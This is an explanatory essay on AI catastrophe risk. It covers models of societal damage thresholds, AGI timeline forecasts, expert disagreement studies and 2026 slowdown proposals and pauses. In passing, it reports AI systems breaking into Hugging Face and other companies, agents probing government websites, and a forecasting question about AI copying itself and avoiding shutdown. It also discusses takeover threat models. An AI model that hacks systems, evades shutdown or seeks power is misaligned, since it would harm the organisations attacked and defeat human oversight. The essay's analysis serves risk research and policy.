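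The theory gives good reason to expect triggers but less reason to expect society-wide collapse, because an accident can destroy a plant without spreading beyond it. Later researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that had avoided catastrophe despite such conditions, including air traffic control and naval aircraft carriers. Their record suggests that training and organisation can make accidents much rarer, though few AI developers have had decades to build such habits.

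Lawrence and colleagues apply similar ideas to the whole world. They use "polycrisis" for crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and together significantly harm humanity's prospects. Besides common stresses and domino effects, they identify feedback between systems as a third pathway. For example, an economic slump could strengthen nationalist governments, whose trade barriers would deepen the slump.

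In the damage equation, the slow stresses raise a and the trigger is the shock. The financial crisis of 2008 fits this account well. Banks had spent years accumulating opaque mortgage investments and debts to one another before the failure of Lehman Brothers set off a chain of defaults. Central banks then stopped the chain with rescues and cheap money, so a runaway can sometimes be controlled after it has begun. On a much smaller scale, a pause in trading ended the flash crash of 2010.

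Lawrence and colleagues also point out that a crisis can end in a new state that is stable but bad, such as lasting political repression. Gradual disempowerment would be closer to this than to a collapse.

The framework helps researchers separate stresses from triggers, though some critics object that crises have always been intertwined and that a new word adds nothing. The framework doesn't measure how strongly one system affects another, so it can't show whether adding AI to existing stresses would bring the world close to a threshold or only make its problems somewhat worse.

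### Whether AI harms have a threshold

No one has measured the inflow of AI harm, the repair rate or the strength of the feedback for any society. There is no agreed unit for comparing lost jobs, false beliefs and power cuts.

The threshold exists only because of the D² term in the equation. Without that term, damage at a = 0.26 would settle at 0.26, and it would always rise in proportion to harm. Many things do wear out this way. A city's roads, for example, deteriorate one pothole at a time. The threshold would also disappear if people responded to mounting damage with extra repair equal to D², because the two terms would cancel. The adaptation view depends on something like this happening, while the accumulative view depends on repair weakening.

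Feedback might also level off. Damage could then climb steeply or jump to a higher level and stay there, which might look like a collapse to people living through it. A large enough outside shock could also cause a sudden deterioration, so a sudden deterioration would not by itself prove that a society had crossed a threshold.

### What data would show one

Comparing recovery from small and large shocks is a direct test of the feedback. At a = 0.16, the model initially recovers from a shock of 0.1 at a rate of 50% of the shock's size per repair time, but from a shock of 0.5 at only 10%. Without feedback, the two percentages would be the same. Hospitals could run this test by comparing how quickly they recover from small and large AI outages, provided the large ones don't involve a different kind of fault.

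A comparison group would help separate the effect of AI from other causes, as the second lake did. If recovery slowed in cities that had come to depend heavily on AI but not in similar cities that hadn't, nationwide staff shortages could not explain the difference.

Reducing the stress again would provide better evidence. For example, a hypothetical benefits office might handle claims within a week while AI does 40% of the work, but take two months when the share reaches 60%. If waits return to a week as soon as the share goes back to 40%, the change was steep but reversible. If they stay at two months because the experienced clerks have left, the office has two stable states under the same conditions and has crossed a threshold between them. That second result would show a threshold in one office, but researchers would still have to find out whether many such offices could cause one another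 to fail.

To tell whether AI services are prone to sudden collapse, researchers would need a map of which services depend on which, and records of how far each failure spread, including the harmless ones that incident databases usually omit. Watts couldn't tell which real systems behaved like his dense networks because he lacked data on cascade sizes. Such systems would produce many tiny failures, a few enormous ones and almost nothing in between. But his simulations near the dense end produced only one giant cascade in 1,000 shocks, so a log of several hundred AI outages might easily contain none, even if the system was capable of one.

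## How AGI timelines change the forecast of risk

How quickly AI adds to the strain on a society depends partly on when AGI arrives, and forecasts of that date run from the next few years to the end of the century. Forecasts differ partly because they predict different events and partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress. How much an earlier date raises someone's estimate of catastrophe also depends on how dangerous they think a world without AGI would be.

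### What the current forecasts predict

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of its LEAP panel from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

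The experts' date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. On these figures, the chance of AGI does not pass 50% until the late 2050s.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Only about 10% of the researchers contacted replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the journals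 and conferences from which AI Impacts recruits.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be able to do particular kinds of work. Its "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that the top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

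| Forecaster and date of answers | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
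| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The AI Futures Project pushed back its AGI timelines in December 2025, then brought them forward the following April. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to the group, one reason was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one.

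By August, Lifland and colleagues preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract one from the speed-up, so doubling a programmer's speed counts as 1, and estimate how long that number takes to double. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland moved his own median date for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. The group calls the report its biggest single source of evidence for the change, so much of the new forecast depends on findings that outsiders can't fully check.

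### How much of the spread comes from wording

The largest difference in dates appears within the AI Impacts survey. The AI researchers' 50% date was 2042 for automating every task but 2098 for automating every occupation, a gap of 56 years. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though definitions and wording may contribute. By comparison, the LEAP experts' date of 2050 is only eight years later than the AI researchers' 2042.

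Timeline forecasts also depend on how analysts combine survey answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that respondents to AI Impacts' survey each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%. The average is 40%, but the median is 20%.

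Differences in wording explain much less of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the LEAP experts. AI that can automate all white-collar work is close to LEAP's definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project gives such AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP's definition is stricter in some ways, because the system must be on sale, cost little enough and convince most of the panel. Those requirements might add a few years, but the two groups also clearly disagree about the speed of progress.

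The LEAP experts answered six months before METR's report, and one of their short-term forecasts already looks slow. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, while superforecasters expected this by 2028. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos. If the task length kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would pass eight hours by the end of 2026.

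However, AI completing longer benchmark tasks may not mean that AGI is close. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research, where the work is messier. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because it has not published comparable figures, whereas METR's report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

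Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't settle which timeline is right either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how well forecasters had predicted developments in 2025. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Some of the newest warnings concern catastrophe rather than AGI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that predictions of disaster within months remain outliers even among people who fear an AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. Vague terms make the warnings harder to compare. When Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee known as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz,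 replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others something like gradual disempowerment.

### Splitting the risk by timeline

An AGI timeline becomes a forecast of catastrophe only when someone adds two more estimates: how likely a catastrophe is if AGI comes soon, and how likely it is otherwise. The formula is

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI soon) × P(catastrophe if soon) + P(not soon) × P(catastrophe if not soon)

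Anna and Ben are two imaginary experts who estimate the risk of a catastrophe by 2050, and all their numbers are invented. Both put the risk at 20% if AGI arrives by 2030. Anna thinks there is a 50% chance of that, and puts the risk at 4% if AGI doesn't arrive by then. Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance, but puts the risk at 12% if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

- Anna's total is 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.04, or 12%.
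- Ben's total is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.12, or 12.8%.

Anna and Ben forecast nearly the same total risk, at 12% and 12.8%. A survey that asked only for the total would not show that early AGI accounts for 10 of Anna's percentage points and only 2 of Ben's. A measure that halved the danger of early AGI would lower Anna's total by 5 points and Ben's by 1, so they would have quite different priorities.

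They would also react differently to news. If 2031 arrived with neither AGI nor a catastrophe, Anna's estimate would fall to 4% or less, while Ben's could still be close to 12%. If a report like METR's led each of them to add 30 percentage points to the chance of early AGI, Anna's total would rise by 4.8 points and Ben's by 2.4. The effect of a shorter timeline depends on how much higher they think the risk is with early AGI than without it, which is 16 points for Anna and 8 for Ben. Someone who thought the risk was the same either way would not change their total.

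The same formula works with the LEAP experts' median estimates of the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030. These were 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If we ignore speeds in between, a 10% chance of rapid progress gives a total risk of about 0.17%, and a 50% chance gives 0.54%. The shorter timeline roughly triples the estimate but leaves it below 1%.

Public warnings from AI researchers often cover only part of the formula. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several personal estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If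 we assume, for illustration, that such measures have a 50% chance of happening and would reduce the risk to 10%, Williams's overall estimate would be 40%.

Even a complete forecast doesn't show how much evidence supports it. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* suggests that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against an outcome. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) The brief calls the weight of evidence for the outcome "belief", and 100% minus the weight of evidence against it "plausibility". Suppose 5% of the evidence supports a catastrophe, 60% counts against it and 35% doesn't favour either side. Belief is then 5% and plausibility is 40%. An estimate of 12% fits the range of 5% to 40%, but it would also fit a range of 11% to 13%, which would deserve much more confidence.

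### Whether forecasters disagree about when or whether

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues investigated why informed people's estimates of AI risk differ so much. A concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

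Each group had 11 members. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were AI specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, the two groups read background material, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

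The discussion did little to change the groups' risk estimates, which started at 25% for the concerned group and 0.10% for the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

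Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers, usually available by 2030, would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of their examples shows why even an informative question may not help much. Someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happened, their estimate would fall to about 6%, and if it didn't, it would rise to about 30%. The event probably won't happen, so they will most likely end up only slightly more worried.

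The question that would do most to bring the groups' estimates together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, one from each group, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would not settle the question by itself, because the question requires all three abilities.

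The groups mostly wanted different evidence. An alignment solution that experts accepted in theory would lower the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2% but would not change the sceptics' estimate. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour rather than theoretical arguments. The most informative question for each group was whether people who already agreed with it would change their minds. This suggests that trust explains some of the disagreement, and that new evidence may persuade a group only after its own experts accept it.

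The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years, including human extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| The whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

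Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. The concerned group's answers are consistent with a short dangerous period, after which humanity is mostly safe. The sceptics spread the risk over a much longer time, at about 0.10 percentage points a year before 2100, 0.12 in the following century and 0.02 after that.

For this wider set of outcomes, the groups disagreed more about timing than about overall likelihood. The concerned group's estimate was nearly five times the sceptics' for the period before 2100, but only a third higher over the whole period. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

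The concerned participants and the sceptics differed sharply over when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three sceptics said never. Some sceptics expected a few important tasks to keep requiring people for a long time, or progress in robotics to be slow. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The sceptics' reasons are much the same as those Narayanan and Kapoor give for expecting AI to spread slowly.

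The groups still disagreed about whether extinction would happen, at least this century. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being, slightly higher than the concerned group's 2%. Groups with similar total forecasts over a thousand years can therefore have quite different ideas of what would go wrong. Nobody can check forecasts for the year 3000, and many participants said they had little confidence in their long-term predictions.

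### Which compound risks need AGI

If AGI doesn't come soon, the risk depends on how much damage AI can do before it reaches that level. An AI takeover probably requires the most capable systems, though a system might defeat people without matching them at every kind of work. An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do AI research, which may arrive before AI can do every other job. AI that can help design a pathogen could also be quite narrow.

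Most of the harms in Kasirzadeh's perfect storm don't require AGI either. Criminals can already forge videos, governments can automate surveillance, and many organisations can depend on the same flawed supplier. At Hugging Face and in Irregular's tests, AI systems far short of AGI broke into real companies. These cases show that compound failures can happen without AGI, but they don't show that such failures could destroy a civilisation.

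Permanent gradual disempowerment may require more than AGI. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so AI could meet it while still depending on people to repair power lines and build data centres.

The LEAP experts expect AI to transform society even if AGI is late. On average, they gave a 70% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would at least match that of a "technology of the century" (the survey's example is electricity). Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Even if AGI guaranteed an impact that large, most of the 70% would have to come from scenarios without it. A large impact need not be harmful, and 57.5% of the experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

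How much AGI changes the risk also depends on how severe a catastrophe has to be. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, losses of $100 billion were enough to count. The risk of losses that size could be nearly as high without AGI as with it. The risk of extinction is probably much lower without AGI, because most of the proposed routes to extinction require very capable AI.

### Whether a later date helps

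The usual argument for delay is that it would give researchers more time to solve alignment, and governments and companies more time to improve their defences. The sceptics in Rosenberg's study made the related argument that society would respond well if AI showed early signs of harming people.

Delay could also allow more harm to build up. In the earlier example, two invented societies each suffer 4 points of AI damage a year, and collapse becomes possible at 50 points. One repairs 20% of its damage each year and the other only 5%. The example now adds a shock of 30 points when AGI arrives.

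| | Damage if AGI arrives after 5 years | Damage if AGI arrives after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs 20% a year | 13 + 30 = 43 | 19 + 30 = 49 |
| Repairs 5% a year | 18 + 30 = 48 | 43 + 30 = 73 |

Both societies survive if AGI arrives early. If it arrives after 15 years, the fast-repairing society can still barely absorb the shock, but the slow-repairing one can't. Better preparation could reduce the shock, and in the fast-repairing society even a modest reduction would outweigh the extra damage from the delay. In the slow-repairing society, ten more years of preparation would have to reduce the shock from 30 points to about 7 to prevent collapse. Delay therefore helps most where institutions already cope well with AI.

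The effect of a delay on risk also depends on its cause. If governments agree to slow AI development, they have shown that they can act together, and they may use the time to prepare. If a technical obstacle delays AGI, existing AI could keep spreading without anyone preparing for AGI. A major war could also delay AGI, but it would leave societies less able to cope with it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports forecasts from AI Impacts' 2023 survey that assume "science continues undisrupted", so the dates don't fully account for a delay caused by war.

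Even forecasters who have spent weeks thinking about AI risk disagree on whether rapid progress would be a bad sign. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants how their estimates would change if AI drove the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten said the risk of an existential catastrophe would be higher, eight said lower, and four saw no difference. Some thought such growth would mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it could happen only if people had learned to control AI.

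## What to work on first when the dates are uncertain

A government or charity that wants to reduce AI risk has to choose projects before forecasters agree on dates. Securing one company's models might take months, while training a generation of inspectors could take a decade. Toby Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science is 2038. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours Podcast* in 2026, reports that Ord can't rule out such AI within nine months and doesn't think broad uncertainty justifies carrying on as usual.

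### Reasons to prepare for early dates

People who prepare for AGI to arrive in 2028 can turn to slower projects in 2029 if it hasn't come. But if they plan for 2040 and it arrives in 2028, they can't go back and prepare for it.

If AGI comes early, few other people will be ready for it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, points out that if AGI comes late, governments and charities will have had much longer to notice the danger. One more researcher would then make less difference. People who work on AI safety also have unusual influence now, because many work at or with the leading companies. They would probably lose some of that influence if governments took over AI projects or China took the lead.

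Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023. A pause made little sense then, he writes, because models were too simple to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. This argument favours acting shortly before models become dangerous, but nobody knows when they will.

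### Reasons to prepare for later dates

The simplest reason to work on slow projects is that some forecasters, including the LEAP experts, think later dates are more likely. But even a fairly high chance of early AGI doesn't rule them out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives before a five-year programme to train AI inspectors finishes, making the programme useless. The programme keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if its success would do over 25% more good than a quick project that would work whenever AGI arrived.

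Delaying slow work also has drawbacks, because some steps can't be sped up later. An inspector who needs ten years' experience by 2037 has to start by 2027, however much money is available in 2032. Money and expertise can also grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism movement has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by roughly two to six, though a movement can also shrink or drift from its goals.

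Many people hear a named year as a prediction, whatever probability came with it, so *AI 2027* may reduce its writers' credibility if 2027 passes uneventfully. They would then have less influence in 2035, when they might need it more. This risk is mainly a reason to state the odds clearly. It is a weaker reason to delay precautions, because a company can secure its models without telling anyone that a catastrophe is near.

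### How much good the same work does at different dates

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI research might become fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They separate the probability of each date from what they call leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if that date were correct.

For work that prevents an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if AI doesn't take over. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator or a war would have ruined the future anyway. Each estimate of this value is the product of four probabilities: that people avoid extreme concentration of power, that they avoid other catastrophes, that those in charge have good enough values, and that society then reasons and bargains well.

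| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's value | MacAskill's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order. On these figures, an equal reduction in takeover risk is worth about 30% to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. If the two dates are equally likely, focusing on 2027 therefore makes sense only for someone who could reduce the risk by about 30% to 50% more then. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well be able to do this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two.

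The ranking is fragile. The score for 2045 is low mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then and think extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese leadership. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first.

Some work, such as preventing coups or protecting public debate, aims to make the future better if no takeover happens. This work has more leverage if the dates turn out to be later, because people are then more likely to avoid a takeover and benefit from it. Much of what worries Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, calls for this kind of work. But the best time to do it may still be soon, as one of the Delphi experts argued about human agency.

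### Dividing a budget between early and late

Suppose a foundation divides its budget between preparing for early AGI and preparing for later AGI, and returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. Going from $1 million to $2 million then helps as much as going from $2 million to $4 million. The best split gives each case a share proportional to its probability times the value of work in it, because an extra dollar then does the same expected good in either case.

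If p is the probability of early arrival, and the work is worth v times as much in that case, then

early share = pv ÷ (pv + 1 − p)

If the probability is 25% and the work is worth three times as much, the share is 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.75), or half the budget. The table shows the share for other invented values.

| Chance of early arrival | Early work worth half as much | Worth the same | Worth 3 times as much | Worth 5 times as much |
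|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 36% |
| 25% | 14% | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 75% | 83% |

Raising the probability from 25% to 50% moves the early share from 50% to 75%. Raising the value of early work from three times to nine times, with the probability still at 25%, would have the same effect. An argument about the value of early work can therefore matter as much as a large change in forecasts.

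Moderate mistakes in the split do little harm. If the right early share is 75% and the foundation spends 50% early, the result is as bad as splitting the money correctly but losing 12% of the budget. If the right share is 50% and it spends 99% early, the equivalent loss is 80%. The foundation can therefore work with rough estimates as long as it doesn't leave either case with almost no money.

Work for one case often helps in the other, but the formula assumes it doesn't. Suppose the formula gives an equal split, but each dollar of early work also does as much good in the late case as 25 cents spent directly on it. The early share should then rise to 67%. If the figure is 50 cents, the whole budget should go to early work. Late work that also helps in the early case raises the late share instead. Securing a company's computers against theft in 2027 will still help in 2035, but lobbying one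 president's advisers probably won't.

The split also applies to everyone's combined spending. If a field should divide its money equally between early and later dates but already spends $70 million of its $100 million on early ones, the next $40 million should all go to later ones. Individuals can therefore specialise. A senior engineer at an AI company might work on early dates and a student on later ones, even if both have the same AGI timeline.

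### Which measures serve which position

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney weighs general reasons for favouring early or late dates. One reader replied that a table of specific actions would make it easier to prioritise. The table below sorts measures by the danger they mainly address. The times it gives are rough.

| Measures | Position they mainly serve | When they could help | Main drawback |
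|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing frontier development, securing models, emergency planning | Near-term view | Within months or a few years | Can concentrate power |
| Competition policy, labour policy, stronger democratic institutions | Accumulative view and gradual disempowerment | Mostly after several years | May come too late for an early takeover |
| Incident reporting, outside audits, resilient infrastructure | All three positions | From the first year, and increasingly later | Can give false reassurance if done badly |

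The last group is the best place to start because its value depends least on the date. A hospital that can work without its main AI model is safer from a cyberattack next year and from a slow loss of human skills over the next twenty years.

Measures in the first two groups can conflict. An official who can shut down any AI system in an emergency could also use that power against political opponents, or to spare a favoured company. Taylor, writing for Forethought, estimates a 22% chance of a coup in the United States if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 and gives the country a decisive lead over others, compared with 7% for 2045. The case for emergency powers is therefore strongest at the dates when they would be easiest to abuse. Legislators could require a court to renew each order within days, which would delay the first response very little.

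Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a similar objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. His company might gain from lighter regulation, but the danger he describes is real.

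Competition policy can also hinder a slowdown in AI development. Laws against cartels generally stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly could look much the same. Exempting AI companies from these laws would make a slowdown easier but could protect the leading companies from newcomers. Breaking up the leading companies would spread economic power but might add competitors to the race.

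The best-known choices of 2026 mostly concerned slowing development and outside checks, and did little about jobs, market power or democratic institutions.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

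Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories wanted the government's help. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would be better off if they all slowed down, but each gains by not slowing down, whatever the others do, so none of them does. They can escape this with an agreement that outsiders can check and enforce.

The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder notes that the signatories disagree, and the short text leaves open what should trigger a slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), 863 of the 1,134 signatories came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the letter is much weaker evidence of what people at their competitors wanted.

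### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators could publish their main findings without the company editing them, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) says six METR researchers have had this kind of access at Anthropic since mid-October. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the companies have not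 given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators can't easily judge how important the withheld information is.

Amodei's second step has less support than the friendly response to his essay suggests. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue at the same speed while companies withheld some results from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers but would not prevent an accident inside a company. The attack at Hugging Face, for example, came mostly from a model that OpenAI had never released.

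The third step met resistance from both governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI development. China has some reason to be suspicious, since Amodei's plan combines cooperation on safety with limits on chip exports.

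Amodei lists several levels of international agreement, from banning clearly dangerous uses to a broad slowdown or pause. He thinks the latter is unlikely soon because countries could cheat. The White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, though it is far from a slowdown.

### OpenAI's pauses and the White House accord

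OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites, and that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

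OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work at short notice. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what would count as safe enough to continue. Stopping after an incident also doesn't help if the first serious incident is irreversible.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. But the accord is voluntary, like the pause pledge that Anthropic dropped in February. Even Amodei, whose company signed it, argues that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete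 solution.

### Anthropic's delay and the proposed speed limit

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models. It was also moving technical staff to safety and security work. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report.

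Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker contrasts Anthropic's delay with Google's four Gemini 4 releases since mid-October. Anthropic's delay may make its next model safer, but a competitor could use the time to catch up.

Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it gives people time to study each model before using it to help build the next.

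In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI objects that these rules would still allow AI progress to accelerate dramatically. Some arithmetic supports him. A company that has doubled its pace with AI's help might build a new model every 120 days. Even if all capability research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by only 12%, leaving the company 1.8 times as fast as before it used AI. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 75% and remove most of the gain.

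The wait would matter more in an intelligence explosion. If each model had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26, however fast the AI worked. Amodei's longer wait would therefore meaningfully limit an explosion, while Anthropic's present rule is closer to a pause for inspection.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a more basic objection, also in Common Dreams. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one by one could let companies continue as before "with a stamp of approval". Amodei's proposals depend heavily on such judgements, since they include mandatory tests, safety thresholds and government power to block unsafe models. The objection is weaker against a fixed waiting period, which applies whatever the tests find.

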